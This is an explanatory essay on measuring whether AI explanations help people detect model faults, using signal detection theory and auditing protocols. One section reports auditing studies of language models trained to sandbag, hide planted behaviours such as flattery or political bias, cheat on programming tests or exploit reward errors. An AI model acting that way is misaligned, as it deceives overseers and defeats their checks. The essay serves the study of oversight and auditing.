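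In the signal detection model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. In the X-ray study, the AI alone was right about 90% of the X-rays and radiologists with heatmaps were right about 79%, so by overall accuracy the radiologists should have overruled it less. However, they found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, while the AI found only 71.4%, and a missed lesion is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. Radiologists who saw only the AI's score also found 90.4%, so the heatmaps reduced false alarms without causing more missed lesions overall.

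It is less clear that the heatmaps worked by explaining the AI, because they also mark where a suspected defect is. A worker who looks there can see whether a component is missing. People with no factory experience, whom Senoner and colleagues recruited online, gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the workers did (6.3 points in balanced accuracy, compared with 7.7). Comparing the heatmaps with a plain circle around the suspicious region would test whether the explanation adds anything to the location.

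### When people cannot check the answer themselves

Participants in *HIVE* had no such way to check whether classifiers had identified birds and other objects correctly. Most were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that people would have to rely on the explanations. Besides Grad-CAM, the study tested BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match regions to patches of training pictures. In one task, about 50 people per condition saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

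| Explanation | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 32.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 42.4% | 24.4% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 46.4% | 26.8% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 37.2% | 34.0% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM, various objects | 44.8% | 29.2% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| BagNet, various objects | 35.6% | 34.0% | 0.04 | 0.39 |

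In every condition, sensitivity was low and people leaned toward accepting the prediction. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The study had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so it's impossible to say how much of the leaning came from the explanations and how much from a general expectation that the AI would be right.

With such low sensitivity, counting rejections would be an impractical way to compare models. If the rates for Grad-CAM on birds are put into the formula above, a 10-point difference in error rates would change the share of rejected predictions by about half a point. Detecting that change would take more than 100,000 predictions from each model.

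People scored about 40% overall in the four-option task, but their accuracy depended heavily on whether the classifier was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, they picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely better than guessing. When it was wrong, they could still identify the class it had chosen 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps evidently gave people some information about which answer the classifier favored, but almost none about whether that answer was correct.

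More faithful explanations may not solve this. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) built a bird classifier that computes each body part's contribution from that part's pixels alone, so its explanations match its calculations exactly. In a pilot based on the *HIVE* tasks, 33 people saw explanations from this classifier, from Grad-CAM, and from ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, which also explain predictions by parts of the picture. In the four-option task, they chose the correct species 43.4% of the time with the new classifier, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. Only the new classifier's advantage over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant.

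When people judged single predictions, Grad-CAM did best. The published rates convert to a d′ of about 0.77 for Grad-CAM and 0.18 for the new classifier, with c values of 0.20 and 0.32. Each person judged only three predictions per method, so these estimates are very uncertain, and Tomczyk and colleagues are running a larger study. The methods also explained different classifiers, whose errors may not have been equally easy to spot. But even a perfectly faithful explanation could plausibly produce a d′ as low as 0.18. If a classifier mistakes one tern for another because of the shape of its body, the explanation will point to the body, and a person who doesn't know terns will see nothing wrong.

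## Can ratings, automatic scores or machine observers replace human tests?

Detecting a small benefit from an explanation can take thousands of trials, and every new attribution method or color scale needs a new experiment. Developers therefore often ask people how much they like a display, calculate a score from the explanation itself, or use a computer model in place of a human viewer. These substitutes are useful only if they rank displays in roughly the same order as a test of what people can do.

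### Ratings

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of showing readers which sentences a language model may have made up. Twelve people read answers that GPT-5 had written about fictional company documents. Most answers contained a planted statement that the documents contradicted or did not support. Participants had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions and could open the documents to check. GPT-5 also chose which sentences to highlight.

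| Display | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One color for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colors plus written reasons | 86.9% |

Participants then ranked the displays by usefulness and tended to rank those with more information higher. Adding written reasons raised the rankings further but not accuracy. This gap is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because rankings and accuracy put five of the six pairs of displays in the same order. For the sixth pair, the measured difference in accuracy was only 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 4.

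The written reasons may also have discouraged checking. People opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers when the display used separate colors and 9 times when it also gave reasons, although the evidence that the display affected checking was weak. Less checking is risky when the detector is wrong. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the detector's labels for half of the answers. People got 78.6% of the questions right for those answers and 90.0% for the rest, though the two halves may not have been equally difficult. The quiz tested whether people learned the right facts, not whether they flagged false sentences, so it can't be used to calculate hit and false-alarm rates.

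Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) relied on ratings alone in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They showed 128 people seven displays, including a SHAP chart and a heatmap of a circuit board, with and without an explanatory text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust.

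The study did not measure whether people understood the models better, noticed more errors or relied on the predictions more appropriately. Truss and colleagues list these as measures for future work. None of the seven scenarios was designed around a faulty model, so the results can't show whether the additional trust was deserved. A text that raised trust in sound and faulty models equally would shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

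The text beside the circuit board also gave people a reason for trust unrelated to how the model works. It mentioned how much heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy in Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment. This display had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

A performance test can also reveal differences that don't show up in ratings. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 people used attribution maps to judge how accurate an image classifier was. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, but people performed best with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation did best on the automatic scores.

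### Automatic scores

Many automatic scores are meant to measure faithfulness. In a deletion test, for example, a program hides the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and records how quickly the model's output changes. A sharp change suggests that the model does rely on those parts.

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) gave one such test to both people and a classifier. Sixty-two Mechanical Turk workers saw angry and happy faces with some of the pixels hidden. An attribution method determined which pixels stayed visible, and the visible share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60%. The workers named the emotion or answered "I don't know". They were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients. Layerwise relevance propagation, which traces the output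 back through the network and divides it among the pixels, came in between. The classifier's accuracy on the same masked images produced no clear ranking of the methods.

This is weak evidence against automatic scores, because the classifier was poor even at labeling complete faces. Hiding pixels from it could hardly show which ones mattered. It recognized 67% of happy faces and 47% of angry ones, a d′ of about 0.36. Its overall accuracy was 59%, slightly below the 61% it would have achieved by always answering "happy".

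The human ranking has a different problem, which is that the workers judged faces and not the classifier. Kares and colleagues note that guided backpropagation appears to highlight mostly edges, which may make a face easy to recognize whether or not the classifier uses those edges. When few pixels were visible, workers who saw guided backpropagation images also tended to repeat the classifier's mistakes more often.

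In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested more directly whether people had learned how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people for experiments with three classifiers. One told huskies from wolves by the background, one sorted leaves into two plant families, and one often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting. In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the images, so knowing the animals was little help in predicting its answers.

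The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's answer in the last round, for five of the eight conditions. The uninformative maps marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier.

| Maps during practice | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
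| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

If the classifier gave its two answers equally often, people's d′ for huskies and wolves was at least 0.66 without maps and 2.0 with Grad-CAM. The researchers measured usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who had seen maps by that of people who had not, and combining the results over the three rounds. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 for huskies and wolves. Several methods also helped significantly with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes.

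Deletion scores did not predict which methods would be useful. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. Simpler maps, as measured by how well the image files compressed, were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the pattern was unclear for leaves.

The best predictor of human performance was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. In the fox task, every method highlighted regions that looked much alike, so knowing which regions mattered did not help people much. Colin and colleagues proposed this account to explain why the maps had failed, and their 18 data points come from only three datasets. The score may only separate the fox task from the other two, so it still needs to be tested against human performance on new datasets.

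### When the correctness is known exactly

A faithfulness score could fail to predict human performance because it measures faithfulness badly, or because people don't benefit from every improvement in faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled out bad measurement by constructing explanations whose correctness they knew. They generated jagged curves and hid a peak in some and a valley in others. A simulated AI labeled each curve A or B depending on which it contained. Random bumps of similar size made the peak or valley hard to find, but a heatmap highlighted its location.

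The researchers made explanations less correct by moving the highlighted region sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it still covered the feature. Each of 200 people saw only one level of correctness. They completed 20 practice trials with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 new curves, with the heatmaps still visible.

| Overlap with the true feature | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
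|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Approximate d′, assuming no preference for A or B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| People who described the AI's rule correctly | 27% | 33% | 8% | 4% |

People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. A developer who improved a method's correctness from 55% to 70% would therefore raise its score but probably not help users.

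Results also varied widely between people. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many others stayed close to guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, and no score calculated from the explanation alone can show who will learn.

It is unclear whether the displaced heatmaps contained too little information or drew attention to the wrong place. Even at 55%, the highlighted region covered more than half of the peak or valley, so an observer who knew the rule could have looked just beyond the highlighted edge. The researchers generated the curves, so they could calculate how well an ideal observer would do at each level to distinguish the two explanations.

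In the same experiment, 59% of people given fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI works. Agreement was still 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although hardly anyone could then predict the AI's labels. Five ratings, including satisfaction and perceived understanding, correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly near zero otherwise.

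We can learn little from these weak correlations at the two lowest levels, because people there differed little in ability. Guessing on 20 trials would give their scores a standard deviation of 0.11, and the observed values were 0.13 and 0.12. At 85%, people did differ in ability, but most ratings still did not reflect it.

### An audit of Shapley values

Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, divide a prediction among the input features. The value for feature i is a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature joins each possible set S of the others:

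φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it receives only the features in S. Suppose a fraud score is 10 with no information, 30 with only the payment amount, 20 with only the country and 60 with both. Adding the amount raises the score by 20 without the country and by 40 with it, so its Shapley value is 30. The country's Shapley value is 20.

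To calculate v(S), a program has to replace the missing features, for example with zeros, averages or values from other cases. Each choice gives a different version of Shapley values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions with a condition that had no explanation. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases and decided whether each was a risk.

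None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, though the results don't rule out a moderate benefit. The version with the highest estimated accuracy multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.7. For an analyst who is right 80% of the time without explanations, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of 77% to 87%. Estimated confidence was higher with all eight versions, and three raised it substantially.

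Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores predicted how clear people found an explanation and how confident they felt. No score was positively associated with either. Replacing missing features with zeros gave the best deletion score but the lowest clarity ratings. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence.

This analysis compares one substitute for human tests with another, because the researchers did not test whether the scores predicted accuracy. Accuracy also did not differ clearly between the versions, so there was little for a score to predict. No automatic score in any of these studies has reliably predicted how well people will perform. Correctness can separate very good explanations from poor ones when the truth is known, and the similarity of the highlighted regions is a promising candidate.

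### Machine observers

A simulated observer could in principle do better than these scores because it works from the finished image, including the color scale and drawing style. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* describes one for scatterplots. A program passes each plot through filters that respond to edges of different orientations and sizes, then summarizes the responses in about 1,000 statistics. These are thought to resemble the information that early visual areas of the brain retain. A linear classifier then uses the statistics of two plots to predict which shows the stronger correlation.

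The classifier was trained on the correct answers, without any human judgments. Yet at all six correlation levels tested, its just-noticeable differences fell within or right next to the 95% confidence intervals for people. Near a correlation of 0.4, for example, two plots had to differ by about 0.1 to be told apart. Both people and the classifier could detect smaller differences when the correlation was higher.

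That trend alone is weak evidence that the program sees as people do. If the 100 points in each plot are a random sample, their correlation has a standard error of about (1 − r²)/√100, which is 0.084 when r is 0.4 and 0.036 when r is 0.8, so any observer that estimates correlations from the points could become more sensitive as r rises. The close match in threshold size is better evidence, but it comes from one kind of chart and one task. The program also has no attention, memory or reasoning, and it reproduced people's average performance but not the variation between them.

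Success on one visual task may not carry over to another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with people on four tasks that involve grouping: finding the odd color out, counting groups of colored points, recognizing objects from silhouettes and finding the odd object out. The models' rankings on different tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. Among the models that only encode images, DINOv2 agreed best with people about colors but was average on objects, while CLIP was best on objects and unremarkable on colors. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since the color task had only 40 images.

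For silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi also measured whether models and people made mistakes on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model and a person agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched the consistency between two people. An accurate model can therefore still be poor at predicting which images people will get wrong.

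### Validating a simulated observer of explanations

Neither study tested heatmaps or highlighted text, so a simulated observer of explanations would need its own validation. It should receive only the displays that people see, because with the attribution scores it could detect differences that are not visible in the displays. Researchers would compare its psychometric function with people's, using classifiers, faults and attribution methods not used in its training. They would have to compare sensitivity and criterion separately, not just accuracy.

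The observer should also make humanlike mistakes, with a κ between observer and person close to the κ between two people. Color scales provide a good test. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* describes experiments in which people looked for the odd one out among four color-coded maps of data. A rainbow scale worked best when the odd map differed in its overall pattern, and a single-hue scale worked best when it differed in a small local feature. An observer that did not reproduce this reversal would be a poor tool for choosing heatmap color scales.

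Filters that imitate early vision can't predict what people will infer from what they see, which is also part of the task. A language model that also processes images might imitate those inferences, but researchers would have to check whether it shares people's prior beliefs and changes its criterion as they do. They would also need to reproduce the variation between people, because a simulated average participant would not have shown that some people learned Baer and colleagues' task and others did not.

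### Screening out displays that carry no information

The substitutes are best used to reject displays before anyone recruits participants. A pixel comparison is enough to catch identical images from two models. When the images differ, a program can learn to tell a sound model's displays from a faulty model's, as the program behind explainer divergence scores does. If a well-trained program does no better than guessing, people probably won't either.

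Screening can save a lot of work. Suppose the best program reaches a d′ of only 0.1. People who used the displays equally well would score about 53% in a two-way forced choice, and it would take about 2,500 trials to show that this is better than guessing. The researchers could improve the display before testing people.

A failed screening is convincing only if the program could have succeeded. The program may have had too few examples, or it may lack knowledge that people have, such as which objects belong in a stable. Researchers can check this by including displays with an obvious planted difference, which the program should detect, and maps made without the model, on which it should do no better than chance.

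A display that passes the screening contains information, but people may not be able to use it. The human test that follows can be inexpensive if the expected effect is large. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one attribution method on one dataset with 30 participants at about $50.

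## What should an audit that relies on explanations require?

Suppose an organization has displays that carry information about faults, and it has measured how well its auditors (the overseers who decide whether a model may be used) can read them. The reliability of the auditors' verdicts also depends on how common faults are. For example, suppose 1% of models are faulty, and an auditor flags 70% of faulty models and 40% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, the auditor would flag 70 of the 100 faulty ones and 3,960 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 1.7% of the flagged models would be faulty.

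A pass from this auditor is also weak evidence that a model has no fault. Of the 5,970 models that pass, 30 are faulty, so a pass only halves the probability of a fault, from 1% to 0.5%. For half of the flags to be correct without the auditor missing more faults, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. That requires a d′ of about 3, which people did not reach in any of the experiments on choosing between models.

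### Setting the threshold by what errors cost

This auditor has a d′ of 0.78. The table applies the formula for the best c to three costs of a miss, still with 1% of models faulty. The savings are relative to approving every model or rejecting every model, whichever costs less.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Cost saved | Cost saved if d′ were 2 |
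|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.05 | 5% | 0.7% | 1% | 40% |
| 99 | 0 | 65% | 35% | 30% | 68% |
| 500 | −2.08 | 99% | 95% | 1% | 40% |

An auditor with weak evidence is useful only when passing everything and flagging everything would be about equally bad. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the auditor should pass almost everything, and if it is as bad as 500, the auditor should flag almost everything. In both cases the displays hardly affect the outcome. A more sensitive auditor is useful over a much wider range of these ratios.

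Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value explanations in a similar way. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each display goes with each state of the world:

value of information = expected payoff of the best decision for each display − expected payoff of the best single decision for all cases

This sets an upper limit. They then measure the gain in practice, which is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it. A third quantity, the human-complementary value, is how much the available information could add to the decisions people already make on their own. If that is near zero, there is little point in testing the explanation on people.

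In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. A decision-maker then had to use the models' most important internal features to tell which training a model had received. For an ideal decision-maker, the benefit of seeing more features rose up to three features and then leveled off. The actual decision-maker was another language model standing in for a person. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five. It remained well below the ideal, so it did not use all the information in the displays. Whether people would do better is unknown.

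An audit that relies on explanations should include random explanations as a control. In a reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, heatmaps improved people's accuracy by 10 points, but random heatmaps improved it by 7.

### Asking more auditors

If one auditor's d′ is too low, the organization can average several auditors' ratings. The average difference between faulty and sound models stays the same, while the noise shrinks. If the auditors' errors are unrelated, the noise in an average of n ratings is 1/√n of the noise in one rating, so:

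pooled d′ = d′ · √n

An auditor with a d′ of 0.2 would score about 56% alone in a two-way forced choice. Twenty-five such auditors together would reach a d′ of 1.0 and score 76%.

Unfortunately, auditors' errors are seldom unrelated. If the noise of any two auditors has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

pooled d′ = d′ · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a ρ of 0.2, the same 25 auditors reach only 0.42. Adding more auditors raises the result toward a limit of d′/√ρ, which is 0.45 here.

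A shared misconception produces this kind of correlation. Suppose all 25 believe that water is a good reason to label a picture "boat". They will all underestimate the fault in every classifier that relies on water, and averaging can't remove their errors because they go in the same direction. Auditors' errors are also likely to be correlated if they took the same training course or look at the same misleading color scale.

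The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends having two people assess a case in parallel, without knowing each other's verdict. This keeps one verdict from influencing the other, but it doesn't help if both people hold the same mistaken belief. Giving auditors different evidence may help more. If half the auditors used one kind of display and half another, and the two groups' errors were unrelated, the pooled d′ would rise from 0.42 to about 0.55.

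Auditors should also give ratings instead of yes-or-no votes. If the 25 independent auditors only voted, the tally would have a d′ of about 0.8 instead of 1.0, because a vote doesn't record how strong the evidence seemed.

### Blind exercises with language models

In several recent exercises, human teams or AI agents searched language models for behaviors that other researchers had planted. The searchers did not know what the behaviors were. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. All four teams examined a model with a hidden objective, so the exercise could not measure false alarms.

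*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on sound models as well as faulty ones. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognize signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It caught one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three sound models.

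The probes correctly flagged one of the faulty models, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team found the results hard to trust. In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the underperformers' full ability, but some sound models also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that such small numbers can't give reliable detection rates. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, since a team that flipped a coin for each model would get all five right 3% of the time.

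Sheshadri and colleagues worked on a larger scale by replacing the human team with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

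The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, had the audited model continue them, and showed the agent the results. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points for the models trained most thoroughly to hide their behavior.

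Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit overall, though they helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the features, and 15 with the text-continuation tool. In another case, the features pointed toward the planted habit of cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. It failed to draw the inference, just as people do when they see a colored fence and don't consider what it means.

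Repeated runs of the agent also tended to miss the same behaviors. With chat alone, it found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely discovered that another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company. More runs would therefore do little to uncover the second behavior.

Explanations made a clearer difference in an experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's method, one copy of a language model describes part of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers gave these descriptions to an AI agent investigating a model trained to exploit known errors in its reward system. To succeed, the agent had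 to identify this as the reason for the model's odd behavior.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the descriptions and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In these runs the agent could not search the model's training data. When it could search the part of the data where the researchers had planted the relevant documents, it did well without the descriptions, and adding them did not help. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agent found.

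The size of the advantage may depend partly on the grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause that credits it. This is reasonable, but it makes it easier for an agent to succeed if its tool produces such evidence.

Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to read from a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviors that arose naturally. AI agents had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, the written descriptions, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of the three tools improved the predictions. *Activation Oracles* (2025)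 had earlier reported that, on models with planted secrets, the oracles matched or beat the best methods without access to internals on two of three tasks.

Few of these exercises show how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) offer a partial check in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They trained a model on the answers of another model that had no planted quirk, asked it about itself, and had a grader compare its replies with 14 quirks. For 12 of the quirks, the grader never counted more than 1.5% of the replies as confessions at any point in training. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5%. This was because the model often made up a goal when pressed to name one, such as keeping users engaged, and an auditor who believed such a reply would flag a sound model.

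### Is it enough for explanations to suggest what to test?

Many interpretability researchers would object that nobody should approve or reject a model based on an explanation. They think explanations should be used to generate hypotheses, and experiments to test them. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked this way when they noticed color on the source tag and then cut the tag out.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the written descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

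Testing a hypothesis can also be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. An AI investigator tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were causing the error by renaming them "a" and "b", and the error then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2.

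Later tests solve much of the false-alarm problem. Suppose the auditor who flags 70% of faulty models and 40% of sound ones sends every flagged model to a test that catches 95% of faulty models and wrongly confirms 1% of sound ones. If 1% of all models are faulty, about 63% of the confirmed models are faulty, compared with 1.7% of the flagged ones. But the two stages catch only 66.5% of the faulty models, because the 30% that the auditor passes never reach the test. Testing every model would catch 95% of them, but it would require about two and a half times as many tests, and only 49% of the confirmed models would be faulty.

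The objection therefore holds only for positive findings. If an experiment confirms a fault, it doesn't matter whether the display that suggested it was reliable. When an audit finds nothing, the result is reassuring only if the auditors would probably have thought of the right hypothesis, which depends on their hit rate.

Auditors who use explanations to generate hypotheses also need a comparison group, to measure how many more real faults they find with the explanations than without them in the same number of tests. By that measure, the written descriptions helped in one exercise when training data were unavailable, while sparse autoencoders mostly did not help. These auditors should set a low threshold for testing a lead, since a false one adds only one more test.

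### A protocol

Before the audit, the organization should decide which faults matter and how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do, then calculate the threshold and write it down. This prevents auditors from becoming stricter or more lenient once they know which model is at stake. Taylor and colleagues fixed such a rule in advance. Their searchers could win only if they put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for every faulty model and at 50% or less for every sound one.

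Next, auditors should have to pass a test on models whose condition the organization already knows. The test should include models with planted faults, sound models that differ only by random seed, and pairs of displays from the same model. It should measure the hit rate separately for each type of fault, because people in the planted-trigger benchmark found patches and objects much more easily than visual styles.

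Someone must also verify that the planted faults exist. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from the AuditBench collection. Only seven showed their planted behavior in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If the other six behaved like sound models, an auditor with a true hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 40% would appear to have a hit rate of only 56% and a d′ of 0.41 instead of 0.78.

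The qualification applies only to the displays the auditors used. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a tool for describing internal activity and found that every result improved early in training, but further training could worsen results on some auditing tasks. A new version of a tool therefore needs a new test, even if its developers consider it an improvement.

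During the audit, the organization should mix test cases into the real ones. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model for overseeing AI. The software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they caught each one. This keeps screeners alert and measures their hit rate during normal work.

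When real faults are rare, the share of real models that auditors flag is a good estimate of their false-alarm rate, which inserted faults don't measure. With the rates used above and 1% of models faulty, auditors would flag 40.3% of real models, close to their false-alarm rate of 40%. An audit could check this estimate by including models known to be sound.

An audit should report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with the number of cases behind each. Low false-alarm rates are especially hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.7%, auditors would have to judge about 420 sound models without a false alarm. Few organizations have that many models, so auditors should report the upper end of the confidence interval instead of "no false alarms".

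Finally, the report should state the smallest difference that the audit could have found. The auditors' psychometric function makes this possible. For the overseers in the fence example, who chose between pairs of classifiers, the figures would be:

| Independent judgments | Score needed for an 80% chance of beating guessing | Smallest detectable difference in reliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
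| 30 | 76% | 17 |
| 100 | 64% | 10 |
| 400 | 57% | 6 |

Even if the auditors made 30 judgments and reported no difference, one classifier could easily rely on the fence 10 percentage points more than the other. Without the figure in the last column, a reader can't tell whether an audit that found no difference was capable of finding one. The figure applies only when the explanations are displayed honestly, and a developer can make them misleading.

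### What law and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and education. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) summarize the article's provisions on overseers in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Overseers should understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system.

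These obligations do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, introduced the delay, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standardization committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

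Article 14 concerns people who oversee a system in use, so it doesn't directly regulate an auditor who compares two models before purchase. It also sets no minimum hit rate. A provider could supply heatmaps and a stop button without knowing whether anyone can use the heatmaps to detect errors.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test for compliance. In the first, an assessor uses a checklist to ask whether overseers have been trained and warned about excessive trust, and whether a stop button exists. This is cheap, but it assumes these measures work. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set time while the assessor records whether they detect faulty outputs and correctly override them. Experiments could also compare several kinds of explanation. Such testing is expensive, requires expertise in psychology and may need repeating whenever the system or its staff changes.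 The researchers suggest combining the two, such as by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

Checklists seem too weak for explanations in particular. The EDPS, whose guidance does not interpret the law, warns that the assumption that explainable AI improves oversight can mislead organizations. It cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which incorrect treatment recommendations lowered accuracy when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. It still recommends explanations, along with regular external audits of the people who use them. It also presents a proposal for organizations to publish the results of empirical tests of their oversight.

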